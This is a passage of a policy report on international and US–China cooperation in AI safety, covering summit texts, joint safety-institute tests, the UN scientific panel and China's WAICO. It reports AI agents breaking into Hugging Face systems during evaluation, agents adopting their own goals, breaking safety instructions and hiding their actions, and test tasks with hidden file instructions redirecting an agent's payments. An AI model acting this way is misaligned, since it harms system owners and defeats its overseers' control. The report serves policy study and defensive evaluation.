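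Refusing joint projects would not keep much from a rival if researchers publish their results anyway. American and Chinese researchers can both study models with published weights, and Chinese researchers make heavy use of American models. Knight reports in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* that Meta's Llama models featured in 106 Chinese papers at a recent NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

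Rival states can realistically share methods as long as researchers test them on open models. A joint study of an unreleased commercial model would require white-box access. Neither government is likely to allow this, because anyone with that access might be able to copy the model.

### Loss-of-control research

Research on loss of control includes tests of whether a model tries to evade oversight, systems for monitoring it, and training methods that make it easier to correct. Rival states have a clear common interest in this research because no government benefits when an AI system escapes its operators' control. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called on American and Chinese officials to discuss the problem at their September 2026 talks despite their distrust of each other.

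Bucknall and colleagues discuss monitoring systems under infrastructure, but they do not rate this research as a whole. They think rivals could cooperate on evaluating monitoring systems without the same risks as evaluating models, because the test is of the safeguard, not the model. A detailed description of a monitor could still help someone get around it. A training method that works also makes a model more useful to an army or a company, which is RAND's worry about better brakes.

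*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the nuclear locks to argue for sharing any solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sharing it would signal that a state wanted to avoid a race, and other states would probably adopt it. By Ding's reasoning, this is plausible if the solution is as easy to explain as an early lock. If it depends on the details of how a company trains its models, the recipient might need help from that company's engineers, who would have to reveal much more.

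For now, rivals could realistically share information about failures and methods for testing safeguards. Sheehan points out that such conversations do not require trust. An official who says their government takes a risk "very seriously" may be bluffing, but experts can often tell from a technical discussion whether the other side has thought carefully about that risk. These discussions also give each government some evidence against the assumption that its rival is ignoring safety to win.

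### Incident reporting

Countries would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives the report. Bucknall and colleagues classify this as work on protocols. It should reveal very little sensitive information, and the United States may have more to learn from China here than the reverse. RAND notes that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

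The reports themselves are more sensitive. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so the most useful new reports would cover incidents that never became public. But such a report could embarrass a company, show what its unreleased systems can do, or describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that strategic rivalry makes countries less willing to share vulnerabilities, and proposes giving some recipients more detail than others or delaying release. A developer could fix a flaw before telling anyone abroad, but developers in another country whose systems had the same flaw would need the warning immediately.

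Rival states could realistically share definitions and warn each other about serious incidents. A duty to report every incident is much less realistic, because a government could hide one and its rival might never find out.

### Verifying commitments

Research on verification would give countries ways to check commitments on AI, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model. The partners would exchange designs for secure hardware, auditing methods and ways to attack each other's proposals. Joint work is especially useful for verification because a country has more reason to trust a device it helped design. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear testing, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

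Verification can also be designed to limit what it reveals. Aircraft flying under the Open Skies Treaty may carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar approach for AI, modeled on the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia used specially built equipment to monitor each other's nuclear weapons. It also proposes zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could show that it had kept to a limit without disclosing how it trained the model.

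Most of these tools are at an early stage. Formal mathematical verification, for example, cannot yet handle language models or complex autonomous agents. Rivals could develop shared methods now without first agreeing on any limits. Using the tools to enforce a binding commitment would be much harder, because inspectors in a data centre might also learn what chips it contains and how its owners protect them.

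### What researchers already publish together

American and Chinese scientists have long worked together on AI without waiting for their governments. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in about a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses Georgetown University data. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead, though most American safety research still had no foreign co-authors. Their data end in 2022, before the summits began, so they cannot show whether a change of framing affected this work.

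More recent figures cover either all of AI or a neighbouring field. Knight reports that 141 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 13 joint papers between the United States and China, fewer than the 29 with the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada and 14 with Germany. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the two countries' researchers are drifting apart across technology in general.

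Cooperation between scientists therefore seems to have continued, though it is a small part of the work at NeurIPS. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay, claims that cooperation on AI governance research intensified after Washington turned away from safety in 2025. Most of its evidence consists of dialogues, joint statements and a shared glossary, which are easier to produce than joint experiments. Co-authorship counts include only work that researchers were free to publish, so a ban on sharing tests for biological danger could leave them almost unchanged.

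### Where an access framing matters most

The access framing probably matters most for shared infrastructure. A UN advisory body has called for wider access to AI infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues say that sharing it could spread AI's benefits, but they also rate it the riskiest of the four areas they consider. The computing power that would attract a country short of chips is what a government with export controls is trying to withhold. Diplomats who present a joint research cluster as a way to share technology may gain members but lose the country that was going to supply the chips.

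Interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they transfer know-how. If Chinese officials described a joint interpretability project as a way to catch up, American officials would have a reason to block work they might otherwise have ignored.

Incident definitions, protocols and most verification methods contain little that would help a country build better AI. Framing them as access should therefore provoke few objections, but it will not attract many countries either. A government that does not already care about these measures would want something else in return for adopting them.

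Sheehan opposes that kind of exchange between the United States and China. Sheehan argues that if China offered to do more on safety in return for chips, it would treat the work as a concession and do it half-heartedly, and the problem is too difficult for a half-hearted effort. This is a good argument about loss-of-control research, where outsiders cannot easily tell a serious effort from a token one, but it is weaker for verification equipment, which the other side can test.

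## What happened to safety work as the AI summits and the UN turned towards access?

The texts that governments signed at the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 moved a long way from safety towards access. If access crowds out technical safety cooperation, joint testing should have shrunk as the texts changed, especially among the governments that signed the access texts. Joint testing did eventually slow, but those governments were not the first to leave.

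### Four summits and what governments signed

| Summit | Stated theme | Who signed | Severe risk | Access | Technical work started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Help with capacity-building for developing countries | A scientific report and the first AI safety institute |
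| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | AI education, capacity-building, resources for universities and small firms | Plans for a network of institutes and for risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action; inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; not the US or UK | Not mentioned | First of six priorities | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories for energy and jobs |
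| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, UK and China | Not mentioned | The main subject | A voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks |

From the start, fewer countries took part in technical work than signed the declarations. China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, but only ten countries and the EU joined AI companies for a separate session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists them, and China is not among them. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. No testing group had ever included all the participating countries, so the summits' later growth did not dilute one.

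Ministers in Seoul were more precise about severe risk than those at any summit before or since. In their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put these thresholds first in its list of results.

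The same ministers committed to AI education and capacity-building, and to making AI resources easier for universities and small firms to access. Adding access provisions evidently does not have to make safety language vaguer. But Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, and China's absence may have made precise wording easier to agree on.

The Paris statement omits the thresholds, which is the clearest loss of safety work in the summit texts. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and put "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" first among their own priorities. They also included audit among the activities that a new public-interest AI initiative would support, so money for access could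 still pay for some testing.

HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that there were eventually 64 signatories in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Americans gave no immediate reason, while a British spokesperson said the government would only sign initiatives in the national interest. Neither government can have objected to access itself, because both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, when access was even more prominent.

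The New Delhi declaration had more endorsers than any earlier summit's. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the total a few days after the meeting. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by India's embassy in Belgrade, lists Iran and Russia as well as the United States and China. Such a varied group could agree partly because its members mostly just "take note of" voluntary schemes.

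### Three joint tests

Leaders in Seoul also described how their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, might work together. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and jointly creating evaluations and datasets. The leaders wrote only that their steps "may include" these, and did not commit to any of them.

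The institutes acted on the statement anyway by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. China, India and all the countries of Latin America and the Middle East are absent.

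The network began with a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute ran one of them, a test in 14 languages, and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

In February 2025 the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English, using a method described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They started with about 700 English prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and translated most of them into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute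 then ran the prompts on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language checked its judgments.

Humans accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, both models did noticeably worse in English than in their best other language.

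The judge model was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted because of the warning. A developer relying on this judge alone would overestimate its model's safety.

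The institutes also learned that translating a prompt is not enough. Canadian reviewers checked answers in Cantonese. One prompt, involving T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was supposed to test whether a model would help violate copyright, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse.

The institutes mostly ran the tests only once in each language and had few reviewers, so the scores are only rough. They also tested cybersecurity in the same exercise, under British leadership.

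In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's tests. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to do unsafely, such as posting several tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

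The tools were simulations, so no agent could do real damage. The institutes tested two models, one with unpublished weights, on 158 tasks in nine languages. This time they also used two judge models. Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Five months after the Paris summit, the network was testing agents, which brought its work closer to the risk of loss of control than testing chatbots had. But an agent that leaks a password in a simulation is still far from one that escapes its operators.

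### When an access concern becomes a safety method

The multilingual tests are the best evidence that a concern about inclusion can improve safety work. Ministers in Seoul had recognised the need for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. Nine months later, the institutes had shown that safeguards and automated judges can fail differently in different languages. People who want to misuse a model can choose whichever language works best, so a weakness in Kiswahili matters outside Kenya too.

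The tests also changed how the institutes work. For the agent exercise, they used two judges instead of one, had reviewers record more about the quality of each answer, and translated the instructions for the judges to see whether this affected the judges' reasoning. All of this required fluent speakers, and a network with more members has more of them.

However, it is not clear that developing countries were responsible for this work. Singapore led it and Japan co-led it, and both are rich countries. The judge also did worst in Japanese. Governments of rich and poor countries alike may simply want AI systems to work well in their own languages.

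People mainly worried about catastrophe could call the multilingual exercise a distraction, because it covered plagiarism and tax evasion but not biological weapons or loss of control. To show that it crowded out other safety work, they would need evidence that the institutes gave up a more serious test to run it. The cybersecurity work continued at the same time, and many of the people who translated prompts and reviewed answers would probably not have been testing for biological weapons otherwise.

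Adan and colleagues object instead that countries can join a test without gaining control over testing. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya reviewed Kiswahili answers produced on Singapore's platform. In the agent exercise, it wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own methods. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. The same is true of Canada, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The published reports may also leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

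Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. This access would be hard to provide, but it would also produce more people who can run a safety test by themselves. Such people are needed most where the judges fail most. The institutes tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, although Indian testers would be well placed to notice the judges' mistakes.

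### From joint tests to shared methods

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026, 15 months after the agent tests. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

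MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* treated the network's name change as part of a trend. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute that February, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* notes. The new names emphasise security and measurement, with no reference to access, so the access agenda is unlikely to have been behind them.

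The network kept working under its new name. It met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a major machine-learning conference and completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the British institute. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out what a model can really do. Members also published advice of their own:

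- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about how an evaluation works. It made an exception for material that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions about biological weapons.
- France's suggested that an evaluator short of time or computing power should first ask which decision the results could change. This is useful advice for a new institute in a poor country, although the French were writing for everyone.
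- Singapore's discussed how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it.

The network has moved from joint tests to shared methods, a lower level of cooperation, and its members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents. The move may be partly sensible, since more tests in Telugu would be of little use until the network finds a judge that can score them. But guidance also costs less than testing, and a network with less political support would probably turn to it too. The institutes' budgets and staff numbers would help to show which explanation is right.

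### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, neither of which set up any testing. The United States led the first, in March, and China led the second, on capacity-building, in July. The American resolution covered access as well as safety. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", presents safety as a means to development.

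That September, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Paris signatories repeated the commitment, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts, who come from every region, first met in March 2026, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

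The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, just before the Geneva dialogue. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, which range from AI science and security to education, culture and child safety. Severe risk remained prominent despite this breadth. At the launch, Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by themselves or in the hands of malicious users. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

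In September the panel released its first brief on a single subject, loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: a goal that an AI system's developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the Hugging Face break-in.

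The panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one organisation can spread across borders.

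Governments that wanted access thus helped create a body that has put loss of control before every UN member. China, India and 56 other countries backed the panel in Paris, including several that had not been at Bletchley. The panel probably chose to write about loss of control because of the incident and Bengio's years of warnings, rather than because of the access framing. But the access agenda did give its work a wider audience. That work is a modest form of cooperation, because the panel assesses evidence that others have produced and does not test models itself.

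Some criticism of the panel concerns how it handles politics. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, even though its report traces harm mainly to their decisions. Policymakers who adopt this definition might find it harder to hold a developer responsible. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues more generally in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments will ignore a panel that doesn't understand political realities, but that a panel under political influence loses its scientific credibility.

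The Global Dialogue met in Geneva a week after the panel's report and has produced less that is relevant to technical work. Its main result was the co-chairs' summary, which stressed capacity-building.

### The report that outlasted the summits' themes

Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which has continued more consistently than anything else that began at Bletchley. The British government told Parliament in 2023 that he would lead a "State of the Science" report to build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers said they looked forward to the final one. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

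The report therefore still covered severe risks after the declarations stopped doing so. It was first called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and its later, shorter title kept the word "safety". The report may have continued to cover these risks partly because scientists can finish a report without every government agreeing on its wording. Ministers can then change a summit's theme without stopping the work, although they can also ignore the result.

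Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not independent. Similar warnings from both should count for less than they would from two unconnected groups.

### Did access cause the changes?

Eight of the network's ten members signed the Paris statement, and all eight took part in the agent tests five months later. The UK and the United States refused to sign; the UK led part of the tests, and the United States did not take part. If supporting access made governments lose interest in safety work, the signatories should have been less likely to take part than the two countries that refused.

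Some signatories became more active. Adan and colleagues count four institutes that ran models in the February 2025 exercise and six in July. France had just hosted the summit that put access first, yet its institute went from supplying a cybersecurity benchmark and reviewing French answers to contributing tasks and running its own variations of the tests. But Japan's role shrank, and there are only ten members, so these numbers are weak evidence.

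The change of government in Washington explains the decline in American participation better. The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024, under President Biden. President Trump took office in January 2025. In the February exercise, the American institute's only recorded role was commenting on the cybersecurity analysis, and by July it was no longer taking part. The United States remained in the network, however. Members held their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the British institute still listed the United States as a member in 2026.

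A change of government does not always have this effect. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the British institute later led parts of two joint exercises and coordinated the network. The effect depends on whether the new leaders want the work. The American case also cannot explain why the other nine members published no joint exercise after July 2025.

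The missing risk thresholds are harder to explain. The focus on access could have crowded them out, since the French hosts had many other subjects to cover in only two days. This would fit the expectation that a crowded agenda does most harm to work that needs ministers' involvement. But Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit, and thresholds would have meant little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Drafts of the Paris statement would help test these explanations. If they show that negotiators dropped the thresholds before the American election, the new administration could not have been the cause.

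Commercial pressure probably contributed too. Fortune (2026) described the New Delhi week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and cited a $200 billion boost in its headline. When the British government announced the network's new name, it argued that AI adoption brings jobs and new business, and that public trust is vital to adoption. Governments that think this way have reason to keep tests that reassure customers and avoid thresholds that might delay a product. This is roughly what happened, though a press release is weak evidence of why officials acted.

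Commercial pressure is hard to separate from the access agenda, because a company that wants to sell AI in developing countries and a government that wants to buy it cheaply may both prefer light rules. Their interests differ more on market power. The Paris signatories included avoiding market concentration in one of their six priorities, which suits countries that fear depending on a few foreign firms. The New Delhi declaration does not include that aim. A government interested only in access would have had good reason to keep it, so commercial pressure, or the wish to have the United States sign, seems the more likely reason for its absence.

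## Do China and developing countries treat access and safety as rivals?

Chinese diplomats have paired safety with access in every major AI text they have promoted since 2023, and they present the two as parts of one task. But a government can endorse both aims and fund only one, so the pairing matters less for technical safety cooperation than who then tests models and with whom.

### Development and *anquan*

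President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China (2025) sent the same text to a UN panel on science and technology two years later, so it is still the official position. The initiative warns that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, and asks countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security.

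The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies. Official translators usually choose "security". A promise to balance development and *anquan* could therefore be about a model that evades its operators, foreign hackers, or political content that the Chinese government wants removed. Counting how often the word appears would reveal little about how often officials mean loss of control.

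The initiative's more specific parts call for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping AI under human control. They also assert that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and oppose exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct this. American export controls on chips are an obvious target. These demands are compatible, since a country can test its own models and still object to the controls. Access and safety would become rivals if China refused to discuss testing until it got chips, but the initiative sets no such condition.

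In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a second text in New York, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The UN had adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building two months earlier. This second text is mostly about access. The first of its five aims is digital infrastructure, and the last is AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. China also promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

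The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, has more to offer safety researchers. It calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and more work on interpretability. It also lists joint laboratories and platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments as ways to help developing countries. Mutual recognition would require shared methods, the third rung of the ladder of cooperation, and would save small countries from repeating expensive tests. But if a test were flawed, every country that accepted its results could be misled.

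The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, has used similar language. Its leaders agreed to "consistently uphold a balance between development and security" in AI regulation, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In the same passage, they name a bank consortium that could help finance AI projects but describe safe and responsible AI only in general terms.

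### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the following summer, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries.

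The agreement establishes WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Safety is one of its official aims. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

Safety is much less prominent in the plans for what WAICO will do. 第一财经's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a news item from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai based on a state television report, gives three areas of work:

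- Capacity-building comes first. WAICO would use policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research to make AI technology and services easier for developing countries to obtain.
- It would match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage industrial cooperation and support open-source development.
- It would support the UN's role, including by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact.

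None of the three mentions model testing, incident reporting or loss of control. Joint research could include them, but so could almost any cooperation agreement. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, gives a slightly different list. It includes safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, and harmonised technical standards among its main functions. Standards are the most likely route to safety work, because members could agree on how to run a test or what counts as an incident, though they could equally spend years on data formats.

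The agreement also covers WAICO's structure, decision-making and membership, but neither the Foreign Ministry's summary nor the television report names a governing body or a source of funds. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether WAICO will draw on money or staff that could otherwise support model testing.

Officials also promised, according to 第一财经, that membership would not place unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. This makes joining easy for a government that wants good relations with both Beijing and Washington. It also makes WAICO an unlikely place to negotiate binding safety commitments, since any member that disliked a proposed limit could call it unnecessary.

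### From 29 signatories to 38 founding members

Some reports give WAICO 29 founding members and others give 38, and both figures are correct for different dates. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37, so at least one more country must have joined before November, when the ministry gave the figure as 38.

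After the signing, China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision reprinted in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gives the same date. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, and that it would keep working to get WAICO running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, as reported in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement soon afterwards, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

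WAICO was therefore still preparing to start work in November. It has not yet had a programme that could compete with testing or contribute to it, so any effect it has had on safety cooperation must have come from the diplomacy around WAICO.

### What WAICO offers its members

At the Shanghai conference, Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the same idea of access as participation, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), likewise says that developing countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is fragmented. WAICO may improve representation but add to the fragmentation, because it gives governments one more forum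 to attend.

China proposed WAICO, hosts it in Shanghai and has by far the largest AI industry among the countries known to have joined. Membership gives a country no say over models built in California. Whether it brings much influence over Chinese models depends on rules that members have yet to put into practice.

Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If even 50 of those trainees learned to test models for dangerous behaviour, it could make a real difference to countries where almost nobody does this.

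### Frontier safety work inside China

Chinese institutions could teach this kind of testing. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It covers familiar problems such as biased data and leaks of private information, but also the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, added preventing loss of control to the basic principles. The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it more easily than a law.

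An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on the safe and sound development of AI, as Xinhua (2025) reported. The article also supports basic research, so it again pairs safety with development. An article this general gives regulators a basis for later rules but does not itself require developers to run any particular test.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done more detailed work. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. Crossing the "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the "red line" means the risk is unacceptable.

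*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the laboratory's framework to recent Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, collusion between AI systems, and help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

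These results are reassuring only about models from 2025 or earlier. For international cooperation, the choice of tests is more informative than the scores. Researchers in Shanghai tested for many of the same dangers as the British and American institutes, including several related to loss of control. They did this in the same month that the Chinese government proposed WAICO, so promoting access abroad evidently did not stop frontier safety work in China.

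However, China could test models seriously in its own laboratories without cooperating on safety, offering its partners only training and infrastructure. The plans for WAICO look somewhat like this, since its announced priorities omit the subjects that Chinese researchers test for. One innocent explanation is that most members have no frontier developers and asked for something else. Another is that Chinese officials regard the most sensitive tests as a matter of national security, much as American officials do.

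### What developing countries want from safety work

Developing countries have no single position on AI. India has a large software industry and its own AI developers, while many smaller countries depend entirely on foreign models. But their governments often refuse to treat access and safety as rivals. In their 2025 Rio declaration, the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India, Ethiopia and South Africa as well as China and Russia, said that AI governance should both reduce potential risks and meet the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South.

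The disagreement is more often about whose risks count. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues drew on 36 interviews and found several reasons to doubt that standard ways of checking AI for unfairness work in India. Datasets can miss people without internet access, who are disproportionately women and rural communities. Checks built around Western categories can overlook caste, so a system could pass them and still harm people in India.

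The study is about fairness, and its argument does not fully apply to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because a pathogen is equally dangerous whichever country's test finds the problem. But the argument does apply to safeguards, as the safety institutes found in their multilingual tests, and to accidents, which depend on how people use a system. Testing for local harms in these areas takes little extra work and may reveal failures that other testers would miss. It would compete with frontier safety work if a small institute had to choose between hiring a specialist in caste discrimination and one in cybersecurity.

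A second concern is that rich states could use safety to control who gets access to AI. The countries with the most capable models also tend to design the tests and decide what result makes a model too dangerous to share. A government outside this group cannot check whether a refusal to sell reflects a real danger or a wish to stay ahead. China appeals to this suspicion when it condemns exclusive groups in its 2023 initiative. The narrow membership of the institutes' testing network does little to relieve the suspicion.

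The suspicion could be justified even if the danger is real. Letting more countries examine the evidence would help them tell whether a danger is real, because a Brazilian or Indonesian evaluator who had seen a test result showing it would have less reason to call it a pretext. Sharing the evidence would be harder for biological tests, because the test questions can themselves be dangerous.

Other researchers argue that developing countries need safety capacity for their own protection, so safety is more than a concession they make to rich countries in return for technology. Cecil Abungu, who founded an AI safety programme in Nairobi, and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) that severe harm would spread beyond the countries that build the systems, and that governments with weaker institutions may find it harder to recover.

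Safety skills can also support development. A health ministry that can test a diagnostic system in local clinics can reject a bad one before paying for it. Its staff might not be able to test a frontier model for deception, which requires different expertise and deeper access to the model. But they would know how to design a test and report a failure, and some could go on to specialise.

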